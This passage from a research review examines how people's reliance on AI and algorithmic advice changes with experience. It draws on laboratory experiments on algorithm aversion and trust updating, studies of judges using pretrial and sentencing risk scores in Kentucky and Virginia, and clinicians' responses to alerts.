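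Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because a participant who expected near-perfect predictions and then saw the model miss by twenty percentiles had learned something true about it. But the model, though imperfect, was still more accurate than the human forecaster, and participants who saw both sets of results had evidence of this. Over only fifteen predictions, someone could beat a better model by luck, but luck doesn't explain why people rejected the model after seeing it do better.

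Participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, whereas a judge can follow a score at one hearing and override it at the next. The experiments therefore show that people are more willing to give up a tool altogether after seeing it make mistakes, but not how often they would follow it case by case.

People's reliance on advice seems to depend less on whether it is labeled "AI" than on their experience with the AI. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people the same advice in four everyday tasks, telling some that it came from a human and others that it came from an AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reanalyzes their data and suggests that people revised their estimates in much the same way under both labels.

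### Whether early mistakes leave a lasting mark

Fifteen practice rounds can't show what happens after a week, so Chacón, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, tracked people's use of algorithmic advice over several days outside the laboratory. Across two studies with 401 participants, people penalised inaccurate algorithms strongly at first, but this penalty faded along a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, the change between the first and second day is as large as that between the second and fourth.

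A fading effect need not mean that trust comes back, because use of the algorithm could drop and then level off without recovering. Chacón and colleagues describe large early changes in advice-taking that then settle down. They conclude that first impressions are crucial, and that an inaccurate algorithm is more likely to get a bad reputation than an equally inaccurate human.

Reliance changes differently with experience for different people. Chacon, Reyes and Kausel (2025), in *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?*, had 427 people predict exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days. Engineers' use of an inaccurate algorithm fell significantly over time, unlike that of other participants. Since the algorithm was inaccurate, this could well be good calibration rather than aversion.

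In two experiments, Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, found that the effect of a substantial algorithm error on reliance depended on whether it happened when people had just started using the algorithm or later on. But timing had no significant effect when people had more control over how they used the predictions. A judge who can override a score at any hearing has a good deal of control, so the timing of its mistakes may matter less to her than to someone who has to accept or reject a tool as a whole.

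Early mistakes by the AI can therefore lower reliance throughout these experiments, though they don't always do so. Wang and Baiocchi also list them among the causes of scepticism in later decisions. It is harder to say whether the effect would last for months, because that depends on what could lead a sceptical person to rely on the AI again.

### Trust as a hidden state

Li, Lu and Yin (2023) treat trust as a hidden state that changes as a person sees the AI succeed or fail. Experimenters can't observe it directly, but they can infer it from how often the person follows the AI. According to Wang and Baiocchi, fitting such models to data on AI-assisted decisions shows that trust can change with the algorithm's performance and other circumstances.

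A simple version with invented numbers has only two states. A trusting person follows the AI in 90% of disagreements, and a wary person in 30%. Each mistake the AI makes turns 40% of trusting people wary, and each correct recommendation turns 10% of wary people trusting again. If 100 trusting people all see one mistake, 40 become wary, and the group's average reliance falls from 90% to 66%. After ten correct recommendations in a row, about 14 are still wary and average reliance is back to about 82%. The average recovers smoothly, although each person who became wary switches back all at once.

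If this AI is right 90% of the time, average reliance eventually settles at about 72%, whether or not the AI made a mistake early on. The effect of an early mistake halves roughly every five cases. First impressions always wear off in such a model, because what happens next depends only on a person's present state. An early mistake could reduce reliance permanently only if the wary state were very hard to leave. This could happen if wary people stopped finding out whether the AI was right, as can occur with selective feedback.

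People's stated beliefs about an AI seem to stay the same after most cases and change after a few. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did ten grammar tasks, ten travel-planning tasks and ten tasks answering questions about images. For each task, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future. The reported belief did not change after 67.3% of the 7,200 trials.

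Biswas and colleagues compared participants' reports with Bayes' rule. They treated each participant's starting belief as a set of imaginary past cases and added each new success or failure to it. If someone starts at 70% and that belief counts as ten past cases, one success should raise it to 73% and one failure should lower it to 64%. On average, participants changed their reports about half as much as the rule implied (a slope of 0.494). On the trials where they made any change, they changed them by almost the full amount (0.949).

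So the average combined reports that didn't move with reports that moved nearly the full amount, which made updating look sluggish in general. This doesn't prove that people ignored two-thirds of the evidence, because, as Biswas and colleagues stress, an unchanged report can hide a small change of mind. Someone who should go from 70% to 73% may not bother to move a slider. They also found that reports were more likely to move when the outcome was further from what the participant expected, which for a trusted AI means when it makes a mistake.

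An AI's accuracy and people's history with it both strongly affect reliance in other repeated tasks too, according to work by Kahr and colleagues that Biswas and colleagues cite. Kahr and colleagues (2024) also examined the correlation between trust in earlier and later interactions. That correlation could have another cause, since someone who trusts machines in general will report high trust both early and late.

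### When an AI fails at something easy

How people judge an AI may also depend on which task it failed. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI much as they would judge a person, and assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. They call this human projection.

The assumption works well for people. Suppose strong maths students solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 20%. If an unknown student fails an easy problem, the odds that he is a strong student fall to a tenth (0.02/0.20). If he fails a hard problem, they only halve (0.40/0.80). But if an AI's mistakes are unrelated to what people find hard, failing an easy problem is no stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

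Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 maths problems from an international school test, and measured how hard each one was by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, but its success was not correlated with how hard they were for people. Dreyfuss and Raux use this early model only to illustrate a mismatch that they think persists in later ones.

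Next, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, while 222 others estimated a random person's chance. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. But participants gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. For every 10-percentage-point increase in human difficulty, estimates fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 for people.

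To see how people learn from a single result, Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one other problem and let them revise an estimate of its performance. Failing an easy problem lowered estimates more than failing a hard one, but the effect was fairly small. Their regressions imply a difference of about 5 percentage points between failures on the easiest and hardest problems in the experiment. Difficulty mattered more for successes, with estimates about 13 points higher after a success on the hardest problem than after one on the easiest.

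Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people would drop the assumption once they had seen enough results. In their experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to delegate a problem to a human or an AI. Half the problems were easy for humans, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for humans, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of both kinds. After each decision, participants learned only whether the one they had chosen succeeded. At the end, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

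The best plan was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would give 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average. Using only the AI would give 13.2, and using only humans would give 10.1. For half the participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The others saw a plain "black box".

| Final choice | Human-like AI (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
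|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| The best plan | 55% | 73% |

Even after 60 decisions, a third of the people who worked with Morgan used it where humans were better. In the black-box group, final beliefs about the AI's success on easy problems no longer correlated with beliefs about its success on hard ones, as one would expect if people had stopped projecting. However, the evidence that a plainer presentation leads to better choices is not strong. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group was also less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The improvement from 55% to 73% comes from this second, smaller sample and has a p-value of 0.046.

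Their mathematical model shows why more experience may not help. Someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity, and sees the AI do better than humans on hard problems, will conclude that it is also better on easy ones. Splitting the work is therefore never a stable choice for a person who projects fully. Not using the AI at all is always stable, because a person who doesn't use it never sees the results that could change her mind.

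The last experiment tested projection on 905 parents and expectant parents, using Dewey, a real chatbot for parenting questions. Dewey picks from answers that people have checked, so it usually fails by giving a sound answer to the wrong question. Asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could make the first mistake.

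All participants read three good answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. One group saw useless answers that other parents had rated as understandable misreadings, and the other group saw stranger ones. In the group that saw the strange answers, belief in Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more than in the other group, and trust fell by 75% more. When offered a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles, 39% of this group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, about 6 people (1.3%) in the strange-answer group and 15 (3.3%) in the other group used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the link choice is the more reliable result.

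In a hospital, projection could make a radiologist distrust his software on the tasks where it would help him most. The software may miss a fracture that any student would spot and still find faint lung nodules better than he does. If he takes the missed fracture as proof that the software is bad in general, he will discount its advice on nodules. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational, since a person who knows little about an AI needs some starting point for judging it. Judging the AI separately on each kind of task would eventually be more accurate, but it would take longer.

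### A hundred and sixty recommendations without feedback

Participants in most of these experiments could see at least some of the AI's successes and failures, but judges and doctors often see very few. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* examines how people use AI advice when they get no feedback at all. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) 377 US residents looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's advice, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The experiment collected 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

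The AI was right on 76.3% of the photographs. Participants' estimates were in the right direction 61.8% of the time at first, and 66.2% of the time after revision. They therefore gained about 30% of the accuracy they could have gained by adopting every recommendation.

How much participants revised depended on where they started. The last column of this table shows what a typical person in each row should do under Bayes' rule if they knew the AI's true error rates and their mistakes were independent of the AI's.

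| Own estimate that the person is over 21 | AI recommendation | Average revision | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | Over 21 | Less than 1 point | Up about 2 points |
| At most 10% | Over 21 | Up 29 points | Up about 4 points |
| At least 90% | Under 21 | Down 20 points | Down about 7 points |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | Up 8 points | Up about 24 points |

People barely changed their estimates when the AI confirmed what they were already sure of. When it contradicted a confident estimate, they revised it much more than Bayes' rule would have. When they were unsure, they made only small revisions, although the advice was most useful in those cases. A judge who behaved like this would take notice when a score contradicted her firm opinion, but would make too little use of it in borderline cases, where she needed help.

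None of this changed noticeably over the 160 rounds, and the accuracy of participants' revised estimates showed no clear trend (p = 0.057). The researchers also checked whether people took less advice after the AI appeared to make a mistake, for example by contradicting someone who was sure of the answer and didn't change it. There was weak evidence of this on the next photograph, but the association was close to zero once they controlled for other factors.

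Telling people about the AI's accuracy also made little difference. Half the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time and saw its error rates with every recommendation, but they revised their estimates much as the others did. At the end, both groups estimated the AI's accuracy at only 67% to 68%. People who never learn the correct answers can compare the AI's answers only with their own, and here the two agreed on 62.5% of the photographs. Participants may well have rated the AI lower because it disagreed with them, though the experiment doesn't test this.

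Together with the earlier experiments, this result suggests that feedback, rather than familiarity, drives the early changes in reliance. Participants who saw 160 recommendations without outcomes over about 40 minutes changed their reliance less than Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did after 15 predictions with outcomes. The tasks and measures differed, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, a judge who rarely learns how her cases ended might keep using a score much as she did in her first week.

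### What remains when the AI is gone

In another kind of experiment, researchers take the AI away and compare its former users with people who never had it. The difference between the two groups is the skilling effect. In Vicente and Matute (2023), people did a medical-style classification task with an AI that made systematic errors, and they kept making the same errors after the AI was removed.

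These later errors are not automation bias in the usual sense, because there was no longer any advice to follow. They are not quite deskilling either, because the participants had learned a wrong rule rather than lost a skill. A general test of ability could easily fail to detect the problem. Suppose a radiologist's software regularly misses one type of lesion, and he learns to overlook it too. If this type makes up 5% of his difficult cases and his error rate on it rises from 20% to 60%, his error rate across all difficult cases rises by only 2 percentage points. To detect the change, the hospital would have to test him on the kinds of cases the software used to get wrong.

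The experiment with photographs provides a related measure, because participants gave their own estimate before every recommendation. The accuracy of these first estimates did not change detectably over the session (p = 0.192). Participants had apparently not learned to judge age better from seeing the AI's estimates for 160 faces, even though the AI was more accurate than nearly all of them. They hadn't become careless either, but they had an incentive to keep trying, since a first estimate was as likely to count towards their bonus as a revised one. A radiologist who always sees the software's boxes before searching the image has no such incentive to keep practising.

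People can also lose the willingness to work at a problem while keeping the skill. A test that measures only correct answers can't separate loss of willingness from loss of skill, because someone who gives up after ten seconds and someone who no longer knows how to do the task both get it wrong. Skills probably take longer to fade from disuse than a laboratory session lasts, so doctors who have performed colonoscopies with AI for months are especially useful to study.

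### Radiologists and online participants

Most people in these experiments were students or online workers with no training in the task. The best comparison with professionals comes from *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023), in which radiologists received an AI's predictions for X-rays, such as a probability of pneumonia. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same image.

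The age-guessers also gave the AI too little weight on average. The researchers who ran that experiment reanalysed the radiologists' data and found signs of two of the same patterns. When the AI was fairly certain, radiologists revised their opinions more if it contradicted a confident opinion, and less if they had been unsure. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, partly because it is harder to tell whether a probability contradicts someone than whether a plain "over 21" does.

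On a single case, radiologists seem to use AI advice much as untrained people do. Training may even make the underweighting worse. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and performed worse as a result. Age-guessers who were more confident in their first estimates also gave the AI less weight, and professionals have good reasons to be confident.

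Professionals and online participants may learn differently over time even if they behave similarly on single cases. A radiologist knows what a missed pneumonia looks like and can often work out why the software went wrong, so he could learn from one mistake to discount its advice on a particular kind of image. An online participant who sees the AI give a wrong answer about a face has little to go on except its overall record. The engineers who gradually abandoned an inaccurate algorithm are slight evidence that background affects learning, though they were forecasting the weather, which wasn't their job.

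### How far the experiments reach

The sessions were short and the sums small, as these four examples show.

| Experiment | Cases | Time | Feedback | Largest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | Up to 15 for practice, then 10 | About 20 minutes | After each practice case | $10 |
| *Learning from an Unknown DGP* | 160 | About 40 minutes | None | $6 |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, delegation | 60 | About 15 minutes | Only on the chosen solver | About $4 |
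| Dreyfuss and Raux, parents | 5 | About 5 minutes | None, but the answers were visibly good or bad | $0.50 |

Experimenters who give feedback usually tell participants within seconds whether the AI was right. A judge gets feedback later and on only some cases, and she then has to remember what score the AI gave. Learning that takes 15 rounds in a laboratory could therefore take her years. She might also learn mostly from the few cases that everybody in the courthouse talks about, which would be very unrepresentative.

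Because the stakes are low, these experiments could understate or overstate how much judges and clinicians rely on AI. A participant who wrongly overrides the AI loses a few dollars at most. A judge who overrides a high-risk score and releases someone who then commits a violent crime may have to explain her decision in public, which could make her follow the score even when she doubts it. A doctor who is liable for a missed cancer might instead check every recommendation more carefully than an online participant would.

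The experiments are probably least informative about attention. Several asked participants for an estimate or a belief on every case, sometimes both before and after the advice, which makes it hard to stop paying attention. Habits such as closing alerts unread have little chance to form under such questioning, but nobody asks doctors at work how much they trust each alert. The absence of change over 160 photographs is therefore weak evidence that these habits don't form at work.

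## Judges who used risk scores for years

Most laboratory sessions last less than an hour, but some American courts have records of judges' decisions from years before and after the courts introduced a risk score. Economists have used these records to study how judges responded and whether the response lasted. The scores in these courts are simple statistical tools. The courts did not assign the scores at random, so it is harder to tell why judges' decisions changed than whether they did.

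### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky judges were already hearing defendants' risk levels in most cases when a state law, HB463, began recommending in June 2011 what to do with them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how bail decisions worked there. A pretrial officer, employed by the court, interviewed each defendant soon after the arrest and filled in a checklist. Most of the points were for criminal history, and some were for the current charge or for personal circumstances such as housing and income. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and gave the risk level but not the points. The judge decided on bail within minutes.

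Before the law, officers could leave the risk level out of the call. The law required them to mention it and to pass on a recommendation to release every low- or moderate-risk defendant without money bail. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that to match what judges were already doing, the state would have had to recommend release for scores below 4 rather than below 14.

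Megan Stevenson, a law professor, was the first to study what happened after the law took effect. In the months that followed, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), reporting on her 2018 study. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the reporter that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

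Stevenson and Doleac (2018) use Kentucky as a case study of how much the effects of risk scores depend on judges. The rise in release without bail overstates how many more people got out of jail, because some defendants who are required to post bail pay it and go home. If a judge drops the requirement, these defendants save money, but they would have been released anyway.

Two other changes make the drift back harder to interpret. Kentucky stopped using this version of the score at the end of June 2013, so judges in 2016 were no longer responding to the score they had heard in 2011. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so some of the easiest cases would never have reached a judge. If police adopted this practice gradually, the share of lenient decisions could have fallen without any judge becoming stricter.

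### The recommendation and the prediction beneath it

A label such as "moderate risk" is a prediction, and "release people at moderate risk" is a recommendation based on it. Courts often introduce both at once, which makes it impossible to tell which one judges respond to. Kentucky introduced the label first. Albright uses about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out the offences for which police were supposed to switch to citations.

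Her first comparison is between defendants who came with a recommendation after the law and high-risk defendants, who never did. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, and there was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. So judges' agreement with the recommendation went from 31% to about 46%, whereas full compliance would have taken it to 100%. Their reliance on it was lower. Out of 100 such defendants, the judges would have demanded money from 69 without the recommendation, and they changed their decision for about 15 of those, or 22%. (This assumes that the recommendation made no judge stricter.)

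The second comparison is at the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A defendant with a risk score of 13 came with a recommendation for release, while a very similar defendant with a score of 14 did not. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation can't explain this whole gap, because the risk label also changed at the cut-off and defendants just above it were more likely to have an old felony conviction. Those differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so this was an increase of about 40%.

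However, the law also made mentioning the label mandatory. If some judges were hearing it for the first time, part of the 6.2 points came from the prediction rather than the recommendation. To estimate how many, Albright looks at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If all judges react to labels in the same way, they must have been using them in 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of cases before the law. The other 20% of cases could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves an increase of 30% to 40% due to the recommendation. The 80% is rough, since Albright has less than three months of data from before the law and the difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant.

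She also looks at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share of lenient decisions still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

Albright thinks the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame. In her model, a judge who demands money bail never looks wrong. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody can tell whether he would have behaved, and if he gets out and commits a crime, the judge's strictness looks justified. A lenient judge looks wrong whenever a released defendant offends, unless she can point to a recommendation from the state legislature. The same mechanism can discourage leniency when a tool recommends strictness. Albright mentions the district attorney in Milwaukee, who faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. The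 calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

The Kentucky results fit this model, but Albright tests it only against the idea that recommendations merely pass on predictions. Some judges may have thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Others may have found it easier to follow the recommendations than to give a reason on every call. Either way, the judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about most of the defendants. They could presumably change back in the same way, so judges may come to rely less on a score without losing faith in its accuracy.

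### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's judges use risk scores when they sentence people. In the early 2000s, the state added two scores to its sentencing guidelines. One, for nonviolent felonies, was meant to keep a large share of low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. The other, for sex offences, was meant to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders. Judges did not have to follow either score.

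Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, find that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The details here come from an earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), which uses two designs. The first, like Albright's, compares offenders just below and just above a cut-off. Nonviolent offenders whose score barely earned them a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders whose score was just high enough to permit a longer sentence got sentences 34% longer than those just below that cut-off. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the guidelines recommended it.

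The second design compares offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the scores were introduced. On average, the chance of incarceration and the length of sentences for nonviolent offenders did not change, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two effects cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac find no robust evidence that crime fell. It should have fallen, even with the same number of people in prison, if the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend.

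Part of the reason is that judges didn't want to lock up young people. Youth is one of the best predictors of crime, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame. The score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 12%. If judges had fully complied with the scores, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

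Stevenson and Doleac also check whether prison made people more likely to reoffend, which would have hidden any benefit. They find that people who had been locked up reoffended less, for as long as seven years after sentencing.

Over the years, judges "appeared to use the risk scores less", according to the study's 2019 abstract. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention the decline and emphasizes judges' other objectives, so the decline is a less secure finding than the effects at the cut-offs.

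### How much judges differ

Individual judges differ widely from these averages. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* finds that even within Virginia, judges varied a great deal in how they used the score and were divided on whether they should. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (2024), a report by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, measures how often individual judges follow a recommendation to release someone before trial. Fifteen per cent of judges follow it less than 40% of the time, and 22% more than 70% of the time.

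Judges who often follow the tool's recommendations release more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom do, yet the recidivism rate of the defendants assigned to them is no different. If the two groups see similar defendants, the stricter judges are detaining many people without preventing crime. The stricter judges tend to override the tool because they give more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and district help predict how often she follows the tool, but half of the variation is unrelated to anything Anwar and colleagues observed.

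Overrides can still be worthwhile if a judge has information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) test this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studies a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to introduce a pretrial risk score. They ask whether a judge's overrides lead to fewer missed court dates and new arrests than if the algorithm had decided whom to release, with the same number of people released.

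Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or get arrested. Suppose also that only 11 would have done so if the algorithm had released the 70 with the lowest scores. Her overrides then caused two additional failures. The difference can't come from her being stricter or more lenient, because both release 70. No one can observe the outcomes of people she detained but the algorithm would have released, so Angelova and colleagues estimate them from other judges' cases. Judges get cases more or less at random, so a more lenient judge will have released many similar defendants. Outcomes under judges of varying leniency therefore show roughly what would happen if everyone with a low enough score were released.

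By this measure, 90% of the judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it. On average, their overrides raise the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would do better if they chose whom to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They override about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so they seem to make better use of information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less accurate judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

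Neither study finds that judges change as they gain experience with a tool. Anwar and colleagues report differences between judges, but a judge's age is a poor guide to how many scores she has seen. Angelova and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They find that judges with good overrides have about as many years of experience as the others. The tool had long been in use in that city, so longer-serving judges had probably seen more of its scores. If this taught them when to override, they should be overrepresented among the best 10%. The main difference was that the best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. However, this study compares different judges, and following the same judges from their first score onwards might give a different answer.

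Judges also differ in which defendants they override the tool for. In another version of her paper, Albright finds that Kentucky's recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, while Anwar and colleagues find that racial gaps in detention shrink as judges follow the tool more often. The two findings are compatible because a lenient recommendation helps a defendant only if the judge accepts it.

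### Why use might fade

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia seem to have responded strongly to the scores at first and less strongly later. At least five explanations are possible, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Whose decisions should change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Judges learn that the score adds little | Judges who have seen many scores and outcomes | Gradually, case by case |
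| Judges disagree with the tool's goals | All who disagree, mostly in cases such as young offenders | At once, or when they notice the conflict |
| Judges fear blame after a visible failure | Judges who saw or heard about the failure | Suddenly, after the event |
| New judges replace old ones | Nobody's, but the average changes | As judges leave |
| Political pressure fades | Everyone's, including new judges' | When attention moves elsewhere |

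Learning about the score is an unlikely explanation for Kentucky. Judges there had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law, and only the recommendation was new. They would have had to work with the levels for years and discover only after 2011 that they were uninformative. Learning is a more plausible explanation for Virginia, where the score itself was new. Future crime is hard to predict, and even under ideal conditions Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. A judge who followed up her cases would have seen many low scorers reoffend and many high scorers stay out of trouble.

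But a score that is often wrong can still be better than a judge. Virginia's score did sort many defendants by risk, and in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges made worse decisions when they overrode the tool. Judges who concluded that their score was useless may therefore have been wrong, perhaps because they saw outcomes only for the people they released. Many may not have examined the score closely. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey of Virginia judges in which only 29% were "very familiar" with the tool and 22% were unfamiliar or slightly familiar with it. By then the state had been using it for well over a decade.

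Disagreement over goals clearly explains a lot of overrides. Virginia's judges wanted to spare young defendants, and Kentucky's had been requiring money bail from most of the people the legislature wanted released without it. But a constant disagreement would by itself produce a constant rate of overrides. Use of the scores would decline only if judges took time to notice the conflict. For example, a judge may have followed the score for a year before she realised that it counts youth against a defendant. That would also be a kind of learning, about what goes into the score rather than how accurate it is. If this happened in Virginia, the decline should be steepest for the youngest defendants.

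In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many judges brought up blame, saying that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. Angelova and colleagues have the best evidence that blame affects decisions. After judges heard a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate ones became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants. Their failure rates did not detectably improve. One case therefore affected decisions in later ones, although the effect came from a defendant's arrest and not from the advice.

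A scare of this kind could cause a lasting decline only if it didn't wear off or new scares followed. Fear of blame can also make judges follow a score more. After Virginia introduced the sex-offence score, which could only authorise longer sentences, average sentences for sex offenders went down. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. Fear of blame could then explain a decline only if this cover weakened over time, which might happen if voters turned out to blame judges whatever the score had been.

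Turnover could lower average use even if no judge changed how often she followed recommendations. Suppose 100 judges each follow 60% of release recommendations. If 30 of them retire within five years and their successors follow only 40%, the average falls to 54%. Since previous occupation and age help predict how often judges follow recommendations, the successors could well differ from the judges they replace. Stevenson's description of judges returning to their old ways suggests that the same people changed, at least in Kentucky, but an interview quote isn't enough to establish this. Researchers could check by including only judges who served for the whole period.

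Fading pressure on judges is the explanation that fits Kentucky best. The state passed its law because its jails and prisons had filled up over the previous decade, and judges may have felt watched for a while. But the law let them override the risk score with a few words, and Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores can bring about reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for ignoring them. This explanation is also the hardest to test because case files don't record pressure, though a newspaper archive might show roughly when public attention declined.

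Interviews also suggest that judges use scores to justify decisions as much as to make them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, who cited scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. This helped them get through heavy caseloads, protect public safety and show that they were following the law while under public scrutiny. Albright's judges seem to have used recommendations as cover for leniency instead, but the two accounts are consistent because Kentucky's law only ever recommended leniency. A judge who uses a score this way will cite it more or less often depending on which decisions she needs to defend that year, so her use of it could fall by half without any change in her opinion of it.

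The people who prepare the score can change too. Ethnographers have described what Albright calls a "decoupling" between how people are supposed to use algorithms and how they do use them. In *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), Riley studies pretrial officers who override a tool's recommendations for personal, professional and organisational reasons. If officers in some county start to override the tool more often, judges there will seem to follow the score less, even if the judges accept whatever the officers tell them. Kentucky's records don't show what officers and judges discussed on the phone.

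### What court records cannot separate

When a whole state introduces a risk score on one day, each judge gains experience with it as the reform gets older and the politics around it change. If a judge decides differently in the fifth year than in the first, it is hard to tell from the records whether the cause is the thousand scores she has seen or something else that changed over those years. Comparing busy judges with others helps a little, because busy judges gain experience faster, but they also have less time for each case. Judges who join later start with no experience when their colleagues have plenty, but they are usually younger, and whoever appointed or elected them may have wanted a different kind of judge.

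Comparisons between defendants have another weakness, because the same judges decide cases in both groups. Suppose scores at first raise the rate of lenient decisions by 10 percentage points for defendants who have them and don't change it for the rest. After two years, judges have learned from the scores that some old offences matter less than they thought, and the rate for defendants without scores goes up by 6 points as well. A researcher who compares the two groups will see the effect shrink from 10 points to 4 and may conclude that judges have lost interest in the scores, when they have actually applied what they learned from them to other defendants. In Kentucky, decisions about high-risk defendants were nearly the same before and after the law, so this kind of learning probably had little effect up to mid-2013.

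Comparisons at a cut-off are ambiguous in a similar way. Defendants with 13 and 14 points, on either side of the cut-off, are almost equally risky. A judge who stops paying attention to the score will treat them alike, but so will a judge who still pays attention to it and has become good enough at judging risk to see for herself that they are alike. The difference in how judges treat the two groups can therefore disappear even if judges still use the score.

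A court can avoid some of these problems by withholding the score in randomly chosen cases, as one in Dane County, Wisconsin, did. The cases with and without a score are then alike on average. Carryover remains a problem, though, because the same judge decides both groups of cases.

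## Clinicians who used alerts and diagnostic AI for months or years

Reliance is easier to track in clinics than in most courts, because an electronic health record can log every alert and whether the clinician accepted it. Most of these logs cover alerts based on simple rules, such as a warning whenever a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. For machine-learning tools, the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where researchers have measured how well doctors who use AI perform without it.

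### Rule-based alerts in primary care

Prescribing software can warn a doctor that a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes, or that the patient is allergic to it. Doctors often prescribe the drug anyway. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many overrides are right, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study of drug alert overrides in primary care on this point (Weingart and colleagues, 2003). In these cases the doctor knows something that isn't in the record, for instance that the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble.

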